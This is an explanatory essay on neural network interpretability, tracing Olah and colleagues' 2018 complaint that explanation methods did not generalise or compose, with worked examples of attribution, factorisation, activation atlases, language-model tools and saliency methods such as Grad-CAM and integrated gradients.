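# Generalisable and composable abstractions in neural network interpretability

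## Neural networks, and a 2018 complaint about how they were being explained

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability research, that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Researchers were already analysing the inner workings of small networks in the 1980s, and the modern work began in the early 2010s, almost as soon as large networks became useful.

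By 2018 researchers had a fair number of methods for explaining neural networks. In March of that year, Chris Olah of Google Brain and six co-authors complained that these methods did not generalise beyond the cases researchers had built them for, and did not compose, meaning that nobody could feed the result of one into another. The complaint concerned networks that classify images, but most of the later evidence on it comes from networks that process text, which have the same basic parts.

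### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neuron (or unit) in an artificial network is one number that the program computes from other numbers. The program multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the review *Deep learning*, named the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most popular such function. It leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron with two incoming values x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the whole recipe is:

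activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.8. Neuron A has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, so its total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4. The total is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Neuron B takes A's activation as its only input, with a weight of 3 and a bias of −0.5. Its activation is 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is the network's output.

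A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. A small increase in the first pixel doubles on its way into A and then triples on its way into B, so the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel is 2 × 3 = 6. For the second pixel it is −1 × 3 = −3. Raising the first pixel by 0.01, to 0.51, raises A to 0.42 and B to 0.76, a gain of 0.06 in B. Multiplying the steps together like this is the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through every layer, from the output back to the input.

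A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes around the current input. If the second pixel brightens from 0.8 to 1.3, A's total falls to −0.1 and ReLU turns it into 0. B's total is then −0.5, so B's activation is also 0. Both gradients are zero at this input, because no tiny change in either pixel would change the output, even though brightening the second pixel reduced the output to 0.

Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. For each weight, a computer works out how much the network's error on some examples would grow if the weight increased slightly. It then changes the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Interpretability researchers use the same calculation, but they hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of an output with respect to the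 pixels or to activations in the middle of the network.

Networks arrange their neurons in layers. The first and last layers have an obvious meaning, since pixel values go in and scores for "dog" or "house" come out. The hidden layers between them are harder to interpret because they have no such labels. LeCun and colleagues describe a typical progression in image networks, from edges in the first layer to small arrangements of edges in the second and then to parts of familiar objects. They stress that no engineer designs these stages. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) make the same point for beginners in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*: a real network has no ready-made detector for paws or whiskers. Training finds patterns in the data, and people afterwards recognise some of them as features.

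### Channels and positions in an image classifier

The network in the 2018 complaint was GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It has just under seven million weights, about a twelfth as many as the 2012 winner.

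GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies each small set of weights at every position in the image. A set that responds to a curved edge in the top left corner also responds to the same edge in the bottom right. The grid of activations that one set produces across all positions is called a channel. A layer has many channels, so its activations form a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position and one for the channel. In the layer that Szegedy and colleagues label 4d, the block has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 activations for a single image. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows with depth, from 112 × 112 positions and 64 channels after the first layer to 7 × 7 positions and 1,024 channels near the end.

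Such a block can be divided in several ways. Fixing a position gives 528 numbers that describe the layer's response at one place in the image. Fixing a channel gives 196 numbers that show where in the image one pattern appears. A single cell is one neuron in the strict sense, though researchers often call a whole channel "a neuron" because all its cells share their weights. Researchers can also study a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of channels, such as two parts of one and one part of another. They can measure how strongly an image activates a direction as easily as they can for a single channel.

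### Transformers

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the list, so at any depth the list is a plain sum of the token's starting values and whatever the components so far have added:

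stream after layer n = starting values + all attention outputs up to n + all MLP outputs up to n

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the tokens' streams. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. One part of its calculation determines which tokens it draws on, and a separate part determines what information it moves. MLP blocks are small networks of ordinary neurons that work on each token separately. They hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

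The sum makes transformers convenient to take apart, since a researcher can ask what each head or block contributed. The stream itself is harder to read. It has from a few hundred numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons. The layers must therefore pass information through a much narrower space than they compute in, and Elhage and colleagues expected that space to be unusually difficult to interpret. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so later researchers looked for meaning in directions more than in single coordinates.

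### The complaint

On 6 March 2018 the online journal Distill published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah, a research scientist at Google Brain, and Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher there, wrote the text. Their co-authors were Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev. The project began in 2015, when Mordvintsev built the first demonstrations. The authors wanted explanations partly to gain confidence about how networks would behave in the real world and to detect bias, and partly out of scientific curiosity.

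They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. One of its channels, for example, responds to floppy ears and raises the score for "Labrador retriever". They provided code for trying their techniques on other models and said the basic ideas would carry over to networks in other domains.

Most of the article demonstrates a system for combining existing methods, but one paragraph near the top makes a complaint about two groups of researchers. Machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods, which Olah and colleagues sorted into three kinds. Feature visualisation uses optimisation to produce an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Attribution scores how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. Dimensionality reduction reduces many numbers to a few, so that a person can plot them. Each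 had been a separate thread of research, and machine-learning researchers had neglected the work of turning them into usable tools. Meanwhile, researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich interfaces for neural networks without engaging deeply with the methods.

According to the article, this led to "impoverished interfaces", of which it gives two examples. One is the saliency map, an attribution to the input that is usually shown as a heat map over the pixels. The other is "correlating abstract neurons", a phrase the article doesn't explain. It probably means showing that a numbered neuron's activity rises and falls with something else, such as a class label, when the viewer doesn't know what the neuron responds to. In a blog post announcing the article under the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the usual answer to which neurons fired was something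 like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which they thought was of little help even to experts.

Olah and colleagues wrote that many methods had not become abstractions because "there has not been pressure to make them generalizable or composable". An abstraction here is a method or description that does not depend on the details of its first case, so other people can reuse it.

Laid out as an argument, the paragraph has four premises, and it needs a fifth that the authors did not state:

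1. Researchers studied interpretability methods in isolation from one another.
2. What users got was saliency maps and correlated neurons.
3. Nothing pressed researchers to make their methods general or composable.
4. For that reason, many of the methods never became abstractions.
5. General and composable methods would explain networks better.

The first four premises describe how the field worked, and only the fifth gives a reason to change it. Olah and colleagues clearly believed something like the fifth, since they called the lack of abstractions "worse" than the poor interfaces. But it does not follow from the other four. A method fitted to one network and one task might describe that network more accurately than any general method could, and a chain of methods passes the errors of each link on to the next. Such errors were already a concern in 2018. Later in the same article, Olah and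 colleagues acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution techniques were unreliable, and they reported that some of GoogLeNet's neurons responded to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They expected the combined interfaces to improve as better parts became available.

The paragraph also contains two separate causal claims. The first is that isolation led to poor interfaces, and the second is that a lack of pressure kept methods from becoming abstractions. Either could be false even if every description in the paragraph is accurate. For example, researchers may have tried to apply their methods to new networks and failed because the networks' internals had too little in common, in which case more pressure would have led to more failures.

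Olah and colleagues asserted all of this in a few sentences without measuring any of it. That is not a serious fault in the opening of an article about something else, but it leaves the premises unsupported. They cited six works for feature visualisation, eight for attribution, one for dimensionality reduction and three for interfaces. A 2013 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman appears under both feature visualisation and attribution. They also acknowledged "a few exceptions" that had joined deep abstractions to rich interfaces, and cited three. Olah had written one of these and Carter had co-written another. They did not count how many papers combined two methods, or ask users of interpretability tools what methods were available to them.

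Each premise needs a different kind of test. Publications and citations can show how isolated the methods were. Experiments on saliency maps and correlated neurons can test whether those methods served people badly. An absence of pressure is harder to establish because it leaves no direct trace, and the best evidence is what reviewers, employers and funders rewarded. Testing the claim that general and composable methods explain networks better first requires a measure of "better". The usual candidate is faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does, but researchers have measured it in several ways that do not always agree.

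## What it means for a method to generalise and to compose

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the word "abstraction" in two ways. In the complaint, it means a method that other researchers can reuse. Later, Olah and colleagues use "learned abstractions" to mean the patterns a network's neurons detect, such as floppy ears. Methods can generalise and compose, and so can descriptions of these patterns, but in different senses, and it is easy to assume wrongly that a description is as general as the method that produced it.

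A method is an abstraction if one can state its inputs and outputs without mentioning the case it was built for. For example, feature visualisation takes a network, a layer and a direction in that layer's activation space, and returns an image that activates the direction strongly. This definition doesn't depend on any particular network or feature. A description is a claim about part of a particular network, such as "this channel in layer 4d responds to floppy ears". It is an abstraction to the extent that it leaves out the photographs in which someone first noticed the pattern.

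### Generalising

A method generalises across images, layers, tasks or models if people can apply it to new ones without redesigning it and get results as good as before. Software often runs on new material without giving good results. One example comes from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of AI models, which worked with a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report that existing programs for labelling neurons gave descriptions like "snippets of code", which is true of everything that model reads. The team wrote a new labelling program for Python, which produced labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

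A description generalises if it stays true beyond the cases it was tested on. The floppy-ear claim generalises across inputs if the channel also responds to floppy ears in photographs that nobody has checked, and across tasks if it still holds after somebody retrains the network for a different task. Whether it can generalise across layers depends on the network's design. Each layer of GoogLeNet has its own channels, so channel 12 in one layer is unrelated to channel 12 in the next. The blocks of a transformer all add to the same residual stream, so it makes sense to ask whether a description holds across layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that when neurons' outputs are moved to other layers, they keep roughly the same meaning across most of them.

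Generalising a claim across models also requires deciding which part of the second model the claim is about. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a claim about head 1 of layer 3 has no reason to hold for the same-numbered head in a second network, even one with the same design and training data. Trott lists five things that the two parts might share: their function, their depth in the network, when they appear in training, their connections to other parts, and the region of weight space they occupy. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum. Two parts with the same function can sit at quite different depths, so a claim that two networks have "the same mechanism" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these properties the parts share.

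### Composing

Two methods compose when the output of one can be the input of the other, so that the later result depends on the earlier one. A practical check is to change the earlier result and see whether the later one changes too.

Showing two results side by side fails this check. Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare, one of the community tools that Lin and colleagues list, displays two Neuronpedia features next to each other, for example one from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B and one from the version trained to follow instructions. This makes them easy to compare, but replacing the feature on the left has no effect on the one on the right, so the viewer has to do any combining.

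Descriptions compose when accounts of the parts yield an account of the whole. Suppose a researcher knows that a layer has detectors for windows, cranes and water, and how much each contributes to the score for the class "fireboat". If these descriptions compose, the researcher can roughly predict a new photograph's score from which detectors respond to it. Later theorists have tried to state exactly when this inference is valid. A chain of methods can run from end to end without producing any descriptions that compose in this way.

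### The building blocks of 2018

Olah and colleagues first addressed their own complaint with the semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with a feature visualisation of its neuron and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. A viewer who points at a dog's head sees pictures of a floppy ear and a snout instead of "neuron 538". They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

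Their next step was attribution between hidden layers. Most earlier work had attributed class scores to pixels. Olah and colleagues estimated the effect of any neuron on any later target in the same simple way:

effect ≈ activation × gradient of the target with respect to that activation

The target of an attribution can be a class score or a neuron in a later hidden layer. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges that attribution to hidden layers was possible without semantic dictionaries, but "it would have been unclear what the results meant". The arithmetic already composed, so the dictionaries' contribution was to make the intermediate results readable.

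The remaining problem was quantity. Adding up attributions over all the channels at one position shows where the evidence lies but not what it is, and adding them up over all the positions of one channel does the reverse. Keeping every neuron separate leaves tens of thousands of scores. Olah and colleagues therefore grouped neurons by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few groups and allows no negative values. The four operations have different inputs and different ranges of reuse:

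| Operation | Takes | Returns | Redo for each new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A direction in a layer | An image | Model |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations and stored images | Sorted list of images | Photograph, though the stored images last as long as the model |
| Attribution | Activations and a target | Scores | Photograph and target |
| Matrix factorisation | One photograph's activations in a layer | Groups of neurons | Photograph |

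"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also proposes a grammar for interfaces, a scheme for listing the ways their parts can be combined. Every element of an interface displays some *content*, such as activations or attributions, using some *presentation*, such as feature visualisations or ordinary charts. The content sits on a *substrate*, which is a layer divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups. *Operations* filter the content or carry it to another substrate. For example, a semantic dictionary has activations as its content, feature visualisations as its presentation and the neurons of a hidden layer as its substrate.

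The grammar also suggests combinations that nobody has tried. Koh and Liang showed in 2017 how to estimate which training examples most influenced a classification. Olah and colleagues observed that treating training examples as another substrate would let people ask which examples led the network to learn its floppy-ear detector. Such a grammar specifies which pieces can be combined, but a combination it allows can still misrepresent the network.

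### A worked example

Take a photograph of a Labrador on grass and a hidden layer with only four positions and three channels, which respond to floppy ears, fine texture and grass. These activations are invented:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fine texture | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Factorisation looks for groups that each have a fixed mixture of channels and a strength at every position. Multiplying mixture by strength and adding up the groups should come as close as possible to the table. Here two groups reproduce it exactly:

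| Group | Mixture (ear, texture, grass) | Strength (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ground | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |

At the bottom left, for instance, both groups have strength 1, and (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Grouping doesn't reduce the number of values in a table this small, but in GoogLeNet's layer 4d, six groups replace 103,488 activations with 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers.

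Each mixture is a direction in activation space, so it can be used as input to feature visualisation. Given (2, 1, 0), feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates the mixture of two parts floppy ear to one part fine texture, and the image becomes the group's icon.

Attribution then scores the groups. Suppose that at every position, each extra unit of floppy ear raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, each extra unit of texture raises it by 0.1, and each extra unit of grass lowers it by 0.2. The dog group's strengths add up to 4, so it accounts for 4 × 2 = 8 units of ear and 4 × 1 = 4 of texture. The ground group's strengths add up to 3, so it accounts for 3 × 1 = 3 units of texture and 3 × 2 = 6 of grass.

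Dog group: 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4

Ground group: 3 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.9

The sum is 3.5, the same as multiplying the original table by the gradients directly. The two results agree because the factorisation is exact. On a real photograph the factorisation is only approximate, and the scores omit whatever the groups leave out. These methods pass the check for composing, because factoring the table into three groups would change both the icons and the scores. One can also extend the chain by using the strength of the dog group as the target for attribution to the previous layer.

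A notebook in Lucid, the software library that Google Brain released with the article, does the same on a real image. It factors layer 4d into six groups for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, and numbers the groups from left to right across the picture. The first two groups each raise the score for "Labrador retriever" by about 3.75 and slightly lower the score for "tiger cat". The third lowers both scores. The sixth lowers the Labrador score by 2.12 and raises the tiger cat score by 0.77.

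### Hard cases

A gradient heat map can be computed for practically any neural network, since it requires only gradients and an output to explain. However, each heat map describes the network's behaviour on a single input. In the earlier two-pixel network, brightening the second pixel changed both gradients to zero. Concluding from the darker image's gradients alone that the network relies mainly on the first pixel would mean generalising across inputs, which the method does not support.

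The groups have the same limit. Olah and colleagues wrote that "each image requires calculating a unique set of groups". Suppose the next photograph contains a knitted blanket that activates the texture channel at 3 and the other two at 0. No mixture of the dog and ground groups can produce that pattern, because any amount of the dog group also adds ears and any amount of the ground group also adds grass. We have to factor the new image's activations separately, and the resulting groups need not match the old ones. Olah and colleagues pointed to other recent work on directions with a "global" meaning as more promising for studying many images or comparing models.

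Getting the groups themselves to compose was also difficult. To show how a network assembles a dog from ears and snouts, the groups in one layer should combine into the groups of a later layer, but factoring each layer separately does not ensure this. Olah and colleagues tried dividing each earlier activation among the later groups before factoring, in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 2, with attributions of 0.6 to one later group and −0.2 to another, splits into 1.5 and 0.5. This division ignores the sign of each attribution, so it does not show whether a channel strengthens or suppresses a later group. They were "not confident it's the best formalization" and thought later work might replace it.

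The steps of an analysis can each fit the next and still combine to give a wrong answer. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) applied the building blocks to weights instead of activations, a possibility the 2018 article had raised. To relate neurons two layers apart, they multiplied the weights of neighbouring layers and ignored nonlinear steps such as ReLU. They found that this gives misleading results for neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. Such a neuron responds to a boundary in either direction, so a detector of fine patterns two layers back excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others. The two effects cancel in the product, so the detector appears to have no influence. Voss and colleagues also noted that factoring weights separately for each neuron gives each one its own set of components, which makes it hard to understand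 the whole model without converting the components back into neurons.

### What the authors doubted

Olah and colleagues worried that semantic dictionaries depend on each neuron meaning roughly the same thing in every image, and on feature visualisation showing that meaning accurately. In earlier work on GoogLeNet, they had examined the range of images that activate a neuron and generated varied images for it, and many neurons met both conditions. A single stored picture can hide the mixed meanings of the others. They suggest displaying several pictures for such a neuron, or building the dictionary from directions instead of neurons. According to a second notebook in Lucid, groups of neurons may work better for networks whose neurons are less meaningful than GoogLeNet's. If so, the semantic dictionary is a general method, but its usefulness may depend on how meaningful a network's neurons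 are.

More recent evidence weakens this worry, at least for image networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that GoogLeNet's late layers looked incoherent because the network's design was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. Cammarata trained a version with ordinary design improvements on the same data and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

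The other worry was that when two activations interact, the credit each receives can depend on the order in which they are assumed to switch on. Take an output equal to x × y, where both rise from 0 to 1. If x rises first, the output stays at 0 until y rises, so y gets all the credit, and in the opposite order x gets it. Activation times gradient gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. Olah and colleagues considered attribution between neighbouring layers safe because the function from one layer to the next is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they relied on their experience that attribution to high-level features was more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they gave no measurements.

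"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" says that the exact choice of attribution method did not matter for its purposes, since almost any other could be substituted. The interface can display scores from other methods, but the scores themselves depend on the method. The paper's maps of positions already required modified gradients, because GoogLeNet's pooling steps, which shrink the grid of positions, filled the gradients with checkerboard noise. Another network might need a different repair or none.

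### From Lucid to Neuronpedia

Lucid worked with TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, it was last updated in February 2023 and is now archived. Lim Swee Kiat had adapted it to PyTorch under the name Lucent, which Tom Lieberum developed further. OpenAI later produced feature visualisations for every unit of several networks and put them on a website called Microscope, according to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*. This extended the pictures beyond GoogLeNet, but each model needed a new set. According to the Lucid notebook, making the set for GoogLeNet alone takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

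The most direct sequel, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), addressed the restriction to one image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used dimensionality reduction to place these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations, used feature visualisation to draw an icon for the average, and labelled the icon with the class that the average most supported. Each later step uses the output of an earlier one, so the methods compose.

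Descriptions drawn from the atlas passed a test on new images. The atlas showed a detector that seemed to respond both to the stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and gums. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and about 2 in 5 photographs switched to the intended wrong class, or about 1 in 2 with the best choice of corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come from covering part of the picture. However, all the photographs came from the network's training set, and they tested no other model.

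To cover a million photographs, the atlas gave up much of the composition that the 2018 groups had aimed at. Those groups could contribute to a layer-by-layer account of one photograph. The atlas's cells are averages, and Carter and colleagues acknowledged that they "completely lose the original compositional structure" of activations, which are mixtures of a few hundred neurons. Similar features appear at unrelated places in the maps of two layers, so the maps don't show how one layer connects to the next. Atlases of two slightly different models are no easier to compare.

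By 2026 the most active tools of this kind were for language models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs, which show some of the steps a model takes towards an output. It also announced an interactive version on Neuronpedia. The points of a graph are learned features, and attribution determines the links between them. Selecting a point opens a page of the texts that most activate the feature, which serve the same purpose as an icon did for images. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced that the library would run on any model in the widely used Transformers collection, although users still have to supply components made for that model.

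Other recent tools standardise the inputs. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, presents software that uses the same names for 34 places to read or change a model's activations, across designs from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin's team checked its outputs on more than 50 models against other programs and found errors in several of those programs. Standard names let researchers run one experiment on many models, but in each case they still have to answer Trott's question about which parts correspond. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced in November 2026 that the site had added a separate entry for each of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Zach Goldfine has built a tool for repeating published experiments on other models, and its first draft replication repeated an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six open models from three families.

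## Saliency maps: how they work, why they came first and what tests found

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output of a network. The definition of "mattered" varies between methods, and much of the later dispute about saliency maps comes from this.

### Gradient maps and occlusion

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a classifier the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score. The map takes the largest absolute gradient across the three colours of each pixel:

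map at pixel p = max over colours of | ∂(class score) / ∂(colour value at p) |

Taking absolute values discards whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and his co-authors expected the pixels with large values to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge by drawing a box around the highlighted region. With five guesses allowed per image, their method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with fuller supervision. Their result was respectable for a network that had never been trained to locate objects. It shows that the maps tend to highlight objects, but a map could do that without explaining how the network reached its answer.

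Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier really located the object or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and ran the network again at each position. In symbols, the score of a position is:

drop at p = P(class | image) − P(class | image with a grey square at p)

When a grey square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Occlusion needs no gradients and measures how the network's output changes when part of the picture is covered. But it takes a separate run of the network for each position of the square, and a photograph with a grey square may be unlike anything in the training data.

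### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, scored positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels, because that layer still keeps track of place but responds to things like object parts. Their method first gives each channel k a weight, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel's activations, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted activations at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

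weight of k = average over positions of ∂(class score) / ∂(activation of k)

map at position p = max(0, Σ weight of k × activation of k at p)

The invented Labrador example from the previous section had weights of 0.5 for floppy ears, 0.1 for fine texture and −0.2 for grass. At the top left, the activations are 4, 2 and 0, so the map's value is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. The value is 1.1 at the top right and 0.8 at the bottom left. At the bottom right it is −0.6, which the method replaces with 0, so the map is brightest over the dog's ear and dark over the grass.

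Class activation mapping, a method that preceded Grad-CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final stage. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4% in a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, and the researchers also applied it to networks that caption images or answer questions about them. Boxes drawn from its maps missed the object in 56.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network.

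Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, with only 14 × 14 positions for some common networks. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

### Integrated gradients, and a function that levels off

A gradient can be zero for an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

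f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0. Activation times gradient, the rule used in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, therefore gives 2 × 0 = 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

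score of input i = (input i − baseline i) × average gradient for i along the line

With a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. In practice, a computer estimates the average by sampling points along the line. Four samples, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and give the same score. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for real networks.

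Both results are correct. The gradient is 0 because a small change to x at 2 would have no effect, and integrated gradients gives 1 because the function rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and x = 2. If the baseline had been 1, integrated gradients would also have given 0, because the function doesn't change between 1 and 2.

The method came out of an attempt to write down what any attribution should satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues had found that no experiment they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from unnatural test images, so they turned to axioms:

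- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for every input get equal scores, whatever their insides look like.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: for a weighted sum of two networks, the scores are the same weighted sum.
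- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero.

The gradient breaks sensitivity, as the example shows. Averaging gradients along any steadily advancing path from baseline to input satisfies all five axioms, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths can also meet these conditions, but it can give different scores. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, the basis of the popular SHAP scores, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over both orders and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations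 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

### Why heat maps came first

Methods for picturing what a network has learned were published before saliency maps. Erhan and colleagues were already generating images that excite a chosen hidden unit in 2009, and the 2013 papers on gradient maps and occlusion each also contain such a method. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the two lines of work as starting together. An earlier start therefore doesn't explain why saliency methods became dominant. By Davies and Khakzar's account, "interpretation" and "explanation" of a neural network most often meant saliency methods until large general-purpose models arrived.

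Researchers have suggested some reasons why saliency maps came first. Olah and colleagues wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the focus on inputs and outputs was "arguably" due to their clear meaning, which hidden neurons lack. Davies and Khakzar point to the tasks of the time, when most networks were classifiers trained on labelled examples and the natural question was why an image got its label. Both are informed judgements, but nobody appears to have checked them by asking people why they chose saliency methods.

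Saliency methods had other documented advantages. Simonyan and colleagues stressed that their maps require only one backward pass and no annotation beyond the class labels. Selvaraju and colleagues emphasised that Grad-CAM works without changing or retraining the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that even novices could apply integrated gradients. Methods that need little computation and run on any differentiable model plausibly spread faster than methods that require somebody to inspect thousands of neurons. This is an inference, since the papers show that the methods were convenient but not that convenience was why they spread.

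The claim that pictures are appealing also rests partly on inference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) takes the wide use of saliency methods as evidence of their intuitive appeal, which is close to circular. The paper argues more convincingly that this appeal is dangerous, because gradient methods tend to emphasise edges, which people find salient anyway. A map can therefore look right whether or not it reflects the network.

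### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether a saliency map changes when nothing relevant has changed. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same answers, with 98.3% accuracy.

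The neuron from the first section has weights 2 and −1. With pixels of 0.5 and 0.8 and a bias of 0.2, its total is 0.4. After the shift, the pixels are −0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 1.2 restores the total to 0.4. The gradients are 2 and −1 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1.0 and −0.8 to −1.0 and 0.2. Each pixel's contribution therefore changes sign, even though the neuron computes the same total.

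In the experiment, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, and gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline and passed with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps with every baseline they tried. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the image, had the same result as the method it averaged.

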